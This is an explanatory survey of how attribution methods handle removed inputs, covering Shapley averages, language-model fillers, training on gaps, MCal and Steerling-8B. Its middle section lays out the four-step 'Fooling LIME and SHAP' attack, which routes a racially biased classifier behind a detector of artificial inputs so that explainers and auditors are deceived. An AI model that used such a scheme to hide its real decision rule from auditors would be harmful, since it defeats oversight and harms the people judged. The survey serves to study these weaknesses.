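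Frye and colleagues also used the drug survey to train a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features, and recorded how much accuracy each feature added on average. These averages agreed with the conditional scores of one fixed model. This helps show that when a model is good, its conditional scores describe how much each feature reveals about the outcome.

### How impossible inputs distort scores

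Frye and colleagues also tested explanations on generated records of 20 numbers, where the correct explanation was known. In 99 per cent of the records, all 20 numbers were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In the rest, the first five were close to one of these values and the other fifteen were close to the other. A detector learned to identify these outliers perfectly. The correct explanation of an outlier is that its first five numbers don't fit, so Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless those five got the highest scores. Interventional scores were wrong for a quarter of the outliers when the numbers had little noise and for two-thirds when they had the most. Conditional scores were wrong far less often.

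The errors come from mixing records. Suppose the last fifteen numbers of an outlier are close to 1, and the method keeps ten of them. It takes the other ten numbers from a random record, which is a record of zeros about half the time. The detector then receives ten ones and ten zeros and flags an outlier, even though the ten numbers the method kept were normal together.

The "correct" answer here describes how Frye and colleagues made the data, not how the detector works, and a defender of free intervention could object to it on those grounds. But the detector was right every time, and someone who asks why it flagged a record wants to know which five numbers don't fit. An explanation that ranks a normal number above some of those five doesn't tell them that.

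Unrealistic inputs can also distort averages over many predictions. Frye and colleagues averaged Shapley values over a whole dataset, so that each feature's average was its share of the model's accuracy. For a network that classified abalone (a kind of sea snail) as young or old, the interventional method gave one measurement a large negative share, as if the model would do better without it, while the conditional shares stayed positive. Seven of the eight measurements were weights and lengths, which rise and fall together, so the interventional method's mixing of records produces snails whose weights and lengths do not match.

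### Hiding a biased model from the explainer

If a score depends on inputs that never occur in use, the owner of a model can change the score without changing the model's decisions. Frye and colleagues trained a network on the census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further, penalising it whenever switching the entry for sex changed its output. The retrained network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5 per cent of the data and was just as accurate, but its interventional score for sex was zero. Its conditional score for sex remained similar to the original's.

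The score of zero correctly reflects that the new network had stopped using that input. But columns such as "husband" and "wife" reveal a person's sex, and the network still treated men and women almost exactly as before, so a regulator would be wrong to take the zero as evidence of equal treatment.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, went further and hid a classifier that used nothing but race. One of their datasets was COMPAS, which holds the criminal histories and risk labels of 6,172 defendants in Florida. The attack has four steps:

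1. Write a biased classifier that labels a defendant high-risk if, and only if, the defendant is African American.
2. Make artificial records the way the explainer would. For LIME, add random noise to every feature of a real record. For SHAP, replace a random subset of its values with typical values from the dataset.
3. Train a detector to tell real records from artificial ones.
4. Write a harmless classifier that uses only an invented feature unrelated to race. Send records that the detector considers real to the biased classifier, and all others to the harmless one.

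The combined classifier makes biased decisions about real defendants, but LIME and SHAP mostly feed it artificial records, so they mostly measure the harmless classifier inside it. The table shows how often the harmless feature replaced the sensitive one (race, or gender in the German data) at the top of the explanation. The last column gives the share of real cases in which the classifier built to fool SHAP still made the biased decision.

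| Dataset | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Biased decisions kept under the SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The attack on LIME kept every biased decision, but with the attack on SHAP, the owner lost a quarter of the biased decisions in one dataset because the detector misclassified real records as artificial.

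The attack's success also depends on how good the detector is. Slack and colleagues trained detectors of varying quality on COMPAS and measured each with the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. With poor detectors, LIME and SHAP both still ranked race as the most important feature. The attack began to fool LIME only at an F1 score of about 0.8, but then fooled it very easily. It began to fool SHAP at about 0.45, but the effect grew gradually, and hiding race from SHAP completely required a very accurate detector.

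The attack proves that two classifiers can make the same decisions about real people and still get opposite explanations, but not that ordinary models behave this way. Slack and colleagues built the detector on purpose, and ordinary training doesn't reward a model for switching to another rule when an input looks strange. It doesn't prevent switching either, and the artificial records were easy to recognise, so an ordinary model could also respond differently to them because they look strange. Only measurements on that model can show whether it does.

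A more careful intervention, changing only the race in a real defendant's record, would probably have exposed the bias. The result would usually look like another real defendant's record, so the detector would treat it as real and the decision would change. This supports the case for realistic inputs but not for conditional averages, since the auditor would still be setting one value by hand.

Conditional averages can also be manipulated. Yeh and colleagues changed a census model only where data were scarce, keeping its predictions the same on over 99 per cent of test cases, and the conditional score for sex fell by more than half. When the fixed values form a rare combination, the average is taken over a few improbable records, so changing the output on those records changes the score. Interventional scores fell further, however, and became negative.

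Explanation methods have weak points besides averaging over inputs. In *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues attacked methods that search for the smallest change that would get a person a better decision. Their rigged models seemed to require changes of similar size from two groups. Adding a small fixed shift to one group's records made that group's required change about 20 times smaller for one search method and between 2 and 5 times smaller for the other three.

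### Letting a language model fill the gap

These experiments used tables of numbers. For text, the equivalent of drawing "wife" or "unmarried" instead of an impossible value is to use a language model to find words that could fill the gap. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) illustrates why this might matter, using the example of a classifier that treats every ungrammatical sentence as negative. It correctly calls "It's a masterpiece" positive, but deleting any word turns the output negative, so every word seems to matter. In a negative review, deletions change nothing, so no word seems to matter. In both cases, the scores reflect the classifier's reaction to bad grammar, not which words carry an opinion.

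Their method removes word $i$ and averages the classifier's output over the words $w$ that a language model proposes, weighted by how likely each one is in that position:

$$a_i = f(x) - \sum_w p(w \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f(x_{\setminus i}, w)$$

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) uses the same average but compares log odds instead of probabilities. In both papers the candidate replacements come from BERT, a language model trained to predict masked words from the text on both sides. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, but Kim and colleagues found that using only 791 candidates per gap, on average, gave almost the same scores as using all of them.

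One of their examples is the review "It's also, clearly, great fun", which their classifier rated positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered the probability to 0.890, which cut the odds from about 47 to 1 to about 8 to 1. BERT's replacements for the comma included "a", which left the probability at 0.977, and "not", which reduced it to 0.457 but was too unlikely to affect the average much. Over 500 explanations, words that human annotators had marked as neutral got an average score of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with the padding token.

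The choice of filler strongly affects the scores. Harbecke and Alt compared their scores with those from plain deletion. The correlation, which would be 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for film reviews and only 0.25 for judging grammar. The two methods therefore disagree, but the correlations don't establish which is right, and Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that no general test of explanations exists. The grammar task also complicates the idea of a realistic input, because its classifier was trained on ungrammatical sentences and is meant to receive them.

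The user, rather than a language model, can choose the replacements. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods, on the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". Changing only the token "Palm" would probably produce a city that doesn't exist, so the user marks whole units of meaning and gives alternatives for each, such as "Sarah" for "Dave", "Seattle" for "Palm Coast" and "doctor" for "lawyer", or a list of common names to sample from. The city contributed most to the model's continuation "playing golf", while "Dave" and "His" contributed negatively to "cooking".

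Replacements that are natural on their own can still contradict the rest of the prompt. Changing the city but not the state, for example, places Seattle in Florida. Miglani and colleagues suggest treating the city and state as one unit, and the name and pronoun as another. This keeps the text coherent, but the user can no longer tell which part of each pair mattered.

### Fillers that bring their own meaning

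A realistic replacement word always adds meaning of its own. Harbecke and Alt explained a classifier's negative rating of "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". In 100 samples, BERT replaced "forced" with "familiar" nine times, "warm" four times and "beautiful" twice. With "warm", the probability of a negative rating fell to 0.0007. "Forced" received a high relevance score, which it had not received when it was deleted or replaced with an unknown-word token. But part of that score surely comes from "warm" and "beautiful", which praise the film, as a gap does not.

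The scores also depend on the language model that fills the gaps. After Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, the score of "film" in their examples fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. The new scores look more sensible, but the change came entirely from the language model, since the classifier stayed the same.

A filler may also put back what the experimenter took out. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, considered a sentence about people preparing "hot air balloons". If "hot" is removed, BERT gives it a probability of 0.9997 of being the missing word. Let $q$ be the probability of the original word, and $\bar f$ the average output over all the other candidates. Harbecke and Alt's score then becomes

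$$a_i = (1 - q)\,\bigl[f(x) - \bar f\,\bigr]$$

Since outputs lie between 0 and 1, the score of "hot" cannot exceed 0.0003, even if the classifier relies on that word alone. Pham and colleagues confirmed the problem on the log-odds version by randomizing the weights of the classifier's final layer three times. The scores of such predictable words stayed close to zero each time.

A score near zero for "hot" describes the classifier poorly, although a supporter could reasonably answer that the word adds little information to the sentence because "air balloons" already implies it. In the earlier example, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal and the program returns $x_1$, this method would remove $x_1$, restore it from $x_2$ and give a score of zero to the only input the program uses.

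Pham and colleagues found no evidence that replacing a single word with BERT's suggestions works better than deleting it. Kim and colleagues had reported an advantage, but their method and their test both used BERT's replacements. Pham and colleagues reproduced this result, but when they ran the test with deletion instead, the BERT method came last of four. In a fairer test, they removed the top-scored words from all the reviews, trained new classifiers on the remaining text and measured the loss of accuracy. The only statistically significant difference favoured deletion, which lowered accuracy to 74.6 per cent, compared with 76.2 per cent for BERT's replacements.

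They did find a benefit when more text was missing. LIME removes about half the words at a time, and filling those gaps with BERT's best guesses consistently improved LIME's results in the tests with retrained classifiers, though not its agreement with human annotators. This makes sense if text becomes stranger as more words are removed. Deleting one word hardly reduced the classifiers' accuracy, so there was little for BERT to fix.

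Realistic text can also be less effective for some purposes. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compares five ways of making small edits to change a classifier's output. Edits written by large language models read most naturally but often failed to change the output, while older methods that use the classifier's internals to pick substitute words were better at changing it.

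### Credit for words that the model doesn't use

Filling one gap at a time never gives credit to a word the model doesn't use, because the output stays the same whatever fills the gap. Conditional Shapley values can give credit to inputs the model doesn't use, as they did to the unused measurements in the diabetes data.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call this indirect influence. It can be useful. A lender may never record race but use a postcode that reveals it, and an auditor would want to know. In other cases it is misleading, and it makes the scores depend on how the experimenter divides the input. Suppose a program returns 1 if $A$ and $B$ are both 1, where each is decided by its own coin toss, and the data also contain $C$, an exact copy of $B$ that the program never reads. These are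 the conditional scores when all three are 1:

| | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without $C$ in the list of features | 3/8 | 3/8 | |
| With $C$ in the list | 5/12 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Listing the unused copy, $C$, raises the score of $A$ and cuts that of $B$ by more than half. $B$ and $C$ together get less than $B$ got alone. The interventional scores of $A$ and $B$ are 3/8 whether or not $C$ is listed, and $C$ scores zero. Long prompts often repeat names and facts, so they would cause the same problem.

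As a remedy, Frye, Rowat and Feige propose counting only the orderings that add a cause before its effect, where the causal relation is known. A feature that merely copies its cause then gets a score of zero. In the census data, adding sex, age, race and native country before everything else turned sex from a minor feature into the one with the highest score, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours. The method requires knowing which features cause which, and this is known for age and education but hardly for the words of a sentence.

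Kumar and colleagues don't recommend interventional scores either. Suppose a table contains two numbers and their product. Keeping the two numbers but taking the product from another record makes the arithmetic wrong, so the model has to extrapolate. They describe the choice between the two averages as a catch-22 and advise against using Shapley values except in narrow settings.

### Attempts to combine the two views

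Yeh and colleagues tried to keep the advantages of both. They replace removed features with fixed reference values, as Sundararajan and Najmi do, but multiply the output by the probability $p$ of the resulting input:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S}) \; p(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$$

An improbable input therefore contributes little, whatever the model returns for it. They estimate $p$ by training a detector much like the one in the attack on LIME and SHAP. When they repeated their manipulation of the census model, the score for sex hardly changed.

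Multiplying the output by the text's likelihood can make a word rank as important only because the sentence is ungrammatical without it. In the review "The film was not bad", deleting "was" lowered the positive rating only from 0.80 to 0.70. Suppose that "The film was bad" is as likely as the original, but "The film not bad" is only a twentieth as likely. If the original's likelihood counts as 1, deleting "was" lowers the product from 0.80 to 0.035, while deleting "not" lowers it to 0.05, so "was" becomes the most important word in the review. Yeh and colleagues' results on photographs similarly mix effects on output with effects on probability. Removing the pixels that their method ranked highest reduced the product of output and probability faster than the alternatives did, but plain reference values did better at reducing the output alone.

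In *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) address the problem of fillers that restore the missing meaning in images. Blacking out part of a black cat can make the picture more cat-like to a classifier, but a generative model asked to fill the hole may paint the cat back in. They define a realistic input by what the model has learned, whether or not it looks natural to people. When they fill the hole, they steer the image generator away from anything that would raise the classifier's confidence in the original label. This keeps the generator from restoring the cat, but it also makes the filler depend on the classifier under test and biases it against the original label, so the filler is no longer a fair sample of what could naturally have been there.

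### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice of average depends on what the explanation is for. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model responded to. A biologist who trains a model on gene activity usually wants to learn about the genes and cares little about the model itself.

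They tested one case of each kind. For the loans, they ranked each applicant's features by score and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much faster. This was bound to happen with a linear model like theirs, because a feature's interventional score is exactly the change in the prediction from setting that feature to its average.

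Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a model that tends to use only one gene from each correlated group. Conditional scores found more of the 40 genes than interventional scores did, because they also gave weight to genes the model had left out. But interventional scores did about as well when used with a different kind of linear model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours.

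Chen and colleagues conclude that being true to the model is better for most explanations, since most people who ask for one want to understand the model. That counts against conditional Shapley values for language models, but strange inputs can still cause problems. Swapping "Dave" for "Sarah" and "His" for "Her" is an intervention that gives no credit to words the model ignores and produces a sentence anybody might write. But like replacing "not" with "really", it measures one word's effect relative to another's, and ordinary text has no word that means "nothing is known here".

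## The view that models must be trained to handle missing text

Ordinary text has no word that means "nothing is known here", but a model can learn a token that serves a similar purpose. Some researchers think that explanations based on removing text require such a token, because a model never trained on missing text has not learned what to predict when a word is absent. They would train the model on many texts with gaps, paired with the right answers, rather than change how the texts are altered.

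### Removing and retraining

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues used an early version of this idea to test attribution methods. Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), was meant to separate the effect of lost information from the effect of strange input. ROAR removes the parts the attribution method scores highest from every example in a dataset, including the training examples, then trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on examples with gaps, low accuracy suggests that the removed parts held information the task requires. Pham and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they trained new classifiers to compare deletion with BERT's replacements.

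ROAR reveals more about the data than about any one model. Suppose a program returns $x_1$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data. A correct attribution gives all the credit to $x_1$. But when ROAR removes $x_1$ and trains a new model, that model learns to use $x_2$ instead, so accuracy doesn't drop and the correct attribution fails the test. The positions of the removed words can also reveal the label. If opinion words tend to come early in negative reviews and late in positive ones, and an attribution method correctly marks them for removal, the new classifier can learn to predict the label from where the gaps are.

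F-Fidelity, a test that Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids this leak by fine-tuning a copy of the model on inputs with randomly chosen parts removed, so that the gaps carry no information about the label. The test then removes only a random share of the parts an explanation highlights, which keeps the amount of missing input within the range used in fine-tuning. The same copy can be used to test many attribution methods, whereas ROAR requires training new models for each.

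### A score that depends on the random seed

Hase and colleagues wanted to judge single explanations of a particular model, which ROAR cannot do because it needs a whole dataset of explanations. They first concede to the defenders of free intervention that if an experimenter replaces some words and a trained model's confidence drops, the replacement undoubtedly caused the drop. Asking what the output would have been if the altered text had been familiar means asking about a different model, with different training data.

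Hase and colleagues suggest that people expect a score to show how the model has learned to treat a word as evidence. On unfamiliar text, though, the output depends heavily on things that nobody meant to include in the explanation, such as the random seed (which sets the model's starting weights and the order of its training data) and the model prior (the tendencies that come from its design and settings). They call such scores socially misaligned, a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg, because people expect one kind of information from an explanation and get another.

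One example is a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative, using a sentiment dictionary. To explain the model's rating of a word, the experimenter replaces the word with a mask token. Every altered input is therefore the same single mask token, which never appeared in the dictionary. BERT's pretraining did include mask tokens, but it trained the model to fill them in, not to rate their sentiment.

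In a hypothetical example of the problem, two classifiers differ only in their random seed and agree on every word in the dictionary, but one gives the mask a 0.50 probability of being positive and the other 0.80.

| Word | Probability of "positive" in both classifiers | Score if the mask gets 0.50 | Score if the mask gets 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| decent | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

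"Decent" counts in favour of a positive rating in one classifier and against it in the other, although both learned the same thing about the word. The words keep the same ranking here because every score is calculated by subtracting the same number. The ranking may change in longer texts, since each combination of gaps has its own arbitrary output.

Hase and colleagues state what people expect without measuring it, and they leave to future work how strongly seeds affect explanations in practice. They acknowledge that seeds also affect outputs on ordinary text. There, however, the training data pull models with different seeds towards the same answers, and nothing does this for a lone mask. Someone who investigates one deployed model may still want to know how it reacts to a mask, whatever causes the reaction. The score of −0.10 measures that reaction correctly but is a poor measure of what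 the model learned about "decent".

### Training on text with gaps

Hase and colleagues propose Counterfactual Training as a remedy. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens. They tested this in 2021 on BERT-Base and RoBERTa-Base, which each have only a little over 100 million parameters.

They first measured how badly ordinary models handle missing text. They trained each model with ten random seeds on two tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, and rating sentences from film reviews. They then removed a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens from test examples with each of five replacement methods, and recorded the fall in accuracy. Because every method replaced the same tokens, they attributed differences in accuracy to the method.

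Mask tokens and blocked attention did best. Zeroed embeddings were up to 10.45 points worse than mask tokens, and deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than blocked attention. Averaging over replacements written by a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. This is weak evidence about the effect of unfamiliar text, because a replacement like "warm" can skew a classifier's prediction even when the text is familiar.

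Counterfactual Training raised BERT's accuracy on texts with gaps by up to 22.9 points on the sentence-pair task. The choice among the four replacement methods used in training no longer made much difference. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

The explanations often scored worse afterwards. The table gives results for the sentence-pair task, in percentage points of confidence. Random search tries many random sets of words and keeps the best. Parallel local search, which Hase and colleagues introduced, improves ten such sets step by step.

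| Method | Sufficiency (lower is better), ordinary model | Sufficiency, trained on gaps | Comprehensiveness (higher is better), ordinary model | Comprehensiveness, trained on gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| Parallel local search | −1.7 | 14.2 | 88.0 | 86.2 |

The numbers are negative because the selected words alone made the ordinary model more confident than the full text did. Hase and colleagues think that strange fragments can easily push an ordinary model's confidence to nearly 0 or 1, so a search soon finds some that score well. They conclude that it would be a mistake to prefer ordinary models for seeming easier to explain.

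Comprehensiveness, which fell by as much as 24 points on a dataset of yes-or-no questions, may have fallen for another reason. A model trained to answer from a few remaining words should lose less confidence when some words disappear, even if the strangeness of the text plays no part. But this training should also have improved sufficiency, which got clearly worse on the sentence-pair task. That result fits the paper's explanation better, although sufficiency under random search changed little on the other datasets in its main comparison.

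### What a model learns about a gap

Training on text with gaps teaches a model to average over what could have filled them, not to treat them as empty. Suppose a classifier is trained on "The film was ___ bad" with the label of the original review. It does best by estimating how often such a review is positive, given the remaining words and averaging over the possible missing words. This conditional average is much like the one Frye and colleagues trained a separate model to predict.

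In the data where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, a model trained on gaps learns to return 1 if either position contains a 1, and 1/2 if both are missing. Its Shapley values are therefore 1/4 and 1/4, the same as the conditional scores of the original program. The 1/4 for $x_2$ was misleading for the original program, which returned $x_1$ and never used $x_2$, but it is accurate for the new model, which uses $x_2$ whenever $x_1$ is missing. Training on gaps thus settles the dispute over which average to use by producing a model for which masking an input gives the conditional average.

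Training a model to handle missing text has the same weaknesses as that average. A model that has learned to handle gaps will guess that "hot" is missing from "___ air balloons", so "hot" will score close to zero.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) aimed to train models so that masking any combination of tokens produces an input like those seen in training. Its method, masked fine-tuning, adapts a language model to a task using both masked and complete texts. It did not reduce accuracy on complete texts and slightly improved it on some tasks, perhaps because masking discourages overfitting. Training took up to about twice as many passes through the data and was unstable on two sets of artificial reasoning questions.

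The paper also tests whether a model has learned what a mask means. If masks cover the entire text, a classifier can do no better than always predict the most common label. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than this baseline, while models trained on masks about matched it. The test only covers this extreme case, because nobody knows the best achievable accuracy on partly masked text.

### Correcting the outputs instead of the model

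Retraining may be unnecessary if missing input distorts a model's outputs in a regular way. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) studies missingness bias, a systematic skew in predictions that masking causes. In one of its examples, a model detects a tumour in a brain scan but predicts "healthy" after other parts of the image are blacked out, even though the tumour is still visible.

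They measure the bias with a formula from earlier work by Jain and colleagues. Let $p_c$ be the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ the share of masked inputs:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \log \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

If a classifier labels 50 per cent of complete reviews positive but 90 per cent of masked ones, the bias is 0.37. The formula counts every change in these shares as an error, which makes sense for light masking but not for heavy masking. Suppose 60 per cent of reviews are positive and masks cover all the text. The ideal classifier would then label every review positive, as the test with fully masked text requires, but the formula would give it a bias of 0.51.

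Their correction, MCal, leaves the model alone and adjusts its logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each class before turning them into probabilities. If $z$ is the list of logits, MCal replaces it with

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

where $W$ is a table of numbers and $b$ a list. Sridhar and colleagues choose them so that the corrected output on a masked input matches, as well as possible, the class that the same model chose for the complete input. With two classes, there are only six numbers to fit. The fitting problem is convex, which means that any solution that small adjustments cannot improve is the best one overall.

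In the dictionary example, MCal would remove the effect of the random seed. The lone mask always produces the same logits, so the best correction turns them into the share of words that the classifier labels positive. If that share is one half, both classifiers give the mask 0.50, and "decent" scores 0.20 in both.

Longer texts are harder because MCal uses only the logits. For a review with one word missing, the logits don't show whether an output of 0.45 reflects lost information or bad grammar. In the simplest case, MCal applies the same scaling and shift to the log-odds of every text with one word missing. This can change the size and sign of leave-one-out scores, but not the ranking of the words.

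Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on medical images, exam questions and tables of patient data. For the exam questions, they used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and replaced missing words with the string "UNKWORDS". MCal often reduced the bias more than fine-tuning on masked inputs did, although fine-tuning worked better on the brain scans. MCal's advantage is not very surprising, because fitting it pulls predictions on masked inputs towards those on complete ones, and the formula gives better scores when the two are close. With MCal, LIME and SHAP also produced explanations with better sufficiency on the brain scans.

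The best results came from using a separate correction for each share of missing input, but this can give a nonzero score to a word that the model ignores. Removing the word can change which correction applies, and so change the corrected output. A single correction for all inputs avoids this problem, because the corrected output then depends only on the original output.

### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs trained a language model on text with gaps from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe the model, Steerling-8B, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. It has 8 billion parameters, and they present it as an extension of masked fine-tuning to pretraining. They work for Guide Labs, so the company is reporting on its own model.

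They define faithfulness by two conditions, relative to a given model and a given family of interventions:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict what an intervention will do. If $\Delta \ell$ is the actual change in the logit of an output token and $\hat{\Delta} \ell$ is the change that the scores imply, then $|\Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta} \ell| \le \xi$ for some chosen tolerance $\xi$.
- **Validity:** the model's training included such interventions, or prepared the model for them in some other way.

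ContextCite's check on new deletions tests agreement, but the method would not meet the validity condition because it deletes sentences from the prompts of models that were not specially trained on such deletions. Someone who considers any input a fair test would keep agreement and drop validity. The concession by Hase and colleagues partly supports this position, because a score can accurately measure the effect of a strange input. Validity is better understood as a condition on which effects are worth reporting.

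Most language models train only on predicting the next token, so they rarely see a gap. Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model, which learns by filling gaps. Training picks a masking rate $t$, masks each token with probability $t$ and rewards the model for restoring the originals. If $M$ is the set of masked positions and $x_t$ the text with masks, the model minimises the average of

$$\frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{i \in M} -\log p(x_i \mid x_t)$$

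The model writes by filling in a block of 64 masks one at a time, starting with the position where it is most confident. During instruction tuning, Guide Labs also masked tokens in the users' messages, because masks in a prompt could otherwise have become unfamiliar to the model again. The model only had to restore the masked tokens in the replies.

This meets the validity condition well for masks on scattered tokens. It does so less well for whole sentences, because training masked each token independently, and a gap covering exactly one sentence in an otherwise complete passage would have been very rare.

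The token scores that Steerling-8B reports do not come from masking one token and running the model again. They come from Integrated Gradients, with the mask as the reference. Let $e_i$ be the numbers that encode token $i$ and $e_m$ those that encode the mask. The method takes $S$ steps from the mask to the token and averages the gradients of the logit along the way:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} (e_i - e_m) \cdot \nabla \ell\Bigl(e_m + \tfrac{s}{S}(e_i - e_m)\Bigr)$$

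If only token $i$ moves along this path, then with enough steps $a_i$ equals the effect of masking that token. If all the tokens move together, as is usual with Integrated Gradients, only the sum of the scores has to match the effect of masking everything. Only the two ends of the path are states the model trained on, although Madsen and colleagues write that the path runs through such states. The model trained on whole tokens and whole masks, never on an input 30 per cent of the way from a mask to "superb".

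The four reported interpretability measures all concern another part of the model, and none compares these token scores with the effects of masking. That part splits the model's internal state into 33,732 named concepts, 101,196 unnamed features and a remainder. The logit of each output token is exactly the sum of their contributions, so the contributions exactly match the effects of changes made at that point. After instruction tuning, concepts and unnamed features together made up 89 per cent of the contributions, but this figure does not separate the two. A language model rated how well each concept's name fitted the tokens the concept promotes, giving an average of 3.81 on a scale from 1 to 5.

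The development of Steerling-8B also produced some evidence for the validity condition. Guide Labs wanted users to be able to steer the model by adding a concept to its internal state. Pretraining had not included such additions, and after it the steered text was poor and adding some of the rarer concepts had no effect at any strength. The company then compared two further training runs that differed only in whether they included added concepts. Including them raised the quality of steered text from 0.99 to 1.14 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the presence of the concept from 1.21 to 1.24. These gains are modest and concern changes inside the model rather than in its input, but they are what we would expect if the argument for training on interventions is right.

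Too much masking harmed the model. During pretraining, the typical masking rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent, and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. In short follow-up runs, returning to evenly spread masking rates raised the score from 29.8 to 41.6 per cent, while continued heavy masking lowered it to 28.0, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

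Guide Labs compared the finished model with open models of similar size. The table shows average scores on seven tests for the base models and on six for the versions tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | Base model | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

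Madsen and colleagues call Steerling-8B competitive because the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That is fair for the base model, but the instruction-tuned version is about 20 points behind three of the five others. LLaDA is also a masked diffusion model, so learning from masks does not by itself rule out higher scores.

How much masking reduces a model's performance remains unknown. In a series of smaller models, Guide Labs found that adding the concepts reduced performance slightly, and that the reduction did not grow with scale. It tested this separately in masked models and in ordinary next-token models, and did not set out to compare the two kinds.

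### Explaining a different model

The main objection to this approach is that training on gaps produces a different model, as Hase and colleagues concede, and that model's explanations may not apply to the original. An auditor may want to know whether a deployed program uses $x_1$ or $x_2$. If the auditor trains a copy on gaps, the copy will learn to use both, and its scores will be wrong about the deployed program.

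The methods differ in how far they escape this objection:

| Method | Which model it examines | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | New models | Training data and repeated training |
| F-Fidelity | A fine-tuned copy | The model's weights |
| Counterfactual Training, masked fine-tuning | The model in use, if the developer deploys the version trained on gaps | A decision before release |
| MCal | The original model with corrected outputs | Logits for complete and masked inputs |
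| Steerling-8B | The model in use | Choosing this model over stronger ones |

The objection has little force if the developer plans ahead, because the model trained to handle missing text is also the one people use. A loss of 0.7 points of accuracy might be acceptable for a classifier whose decisions have to be justified. Steerling-8B shows that a model that writes text can also be trained this way, though the drawbacks are harder to judge.

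Users of closed models can't retrain them, and MCal is the only one of these methods that might help. It needs logits, which some providers withhold, and it suits questions with a few possible answers better than open-ended writing. When a model writes text, every token in its vocabulary is a class. With Steerling-8B's vocabulary of 100,281 tokens, the table $W$ would hold about 10 billion numbers, more than the model itself has. Sridhar and colleagues suggest keeping only the diagonal of such a large table, which reduces the total to about 200,000, but the correction can then only rescale and shift each token's logit separately. Most people who want to explain a closed model's writing therefore can't train it to handle gaps, and have to fill them with text it can already handle.

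## The view that replacement text should come from the model itself

A language model can fill gaps in text it wrote, so some researchers take replacements from the model under test instead of writing them by hand or using a second model such as BERT. They developed this approach for reasoning models, which write a chain of thought, often more than a hundred sentences long, before they answer.

Each sentence in a chain of thought is an output of the model and then an input to everything the model writes after it. To find out what sentence 12 contributed, an experimenter can cut the text after sentence 11 and let the model continue. The new sentence comes from the same probabilities as the original, so the experimenter doesn't have to estimate what would naturally appear there. The model also rewrites everything that came later, so the new sentence doesn't have to fit text that followed from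 the old one.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy otherwise. (In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing the next action, and here the action is the next piece of text.) Sentences written by hand, by another model, or by the same model in a different context count as off-policy. Being on-policy is a stricter standard than resembling the training data. For example, "But is that ethical?" is ordinary English, but a model halfway through listing emails might almost never write it.

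### Resampling a sentence

Earlier studies often measured a sentence's importance by interrupting the model after each sentence and making it answer immediately. This misses sentences that matter because of what they lead to. If a plan starts a long calculation, a model that has to answer before doing the calculation may be wrong with or without the plan.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model finish instead. To score sentence $S_i$, they follow four steps:

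1. Keep the prompt and the sentences before $S_i$, and cut the rest.
2. Let the model continue to a final answer 100 times. Call the first new sentence $T_i$.
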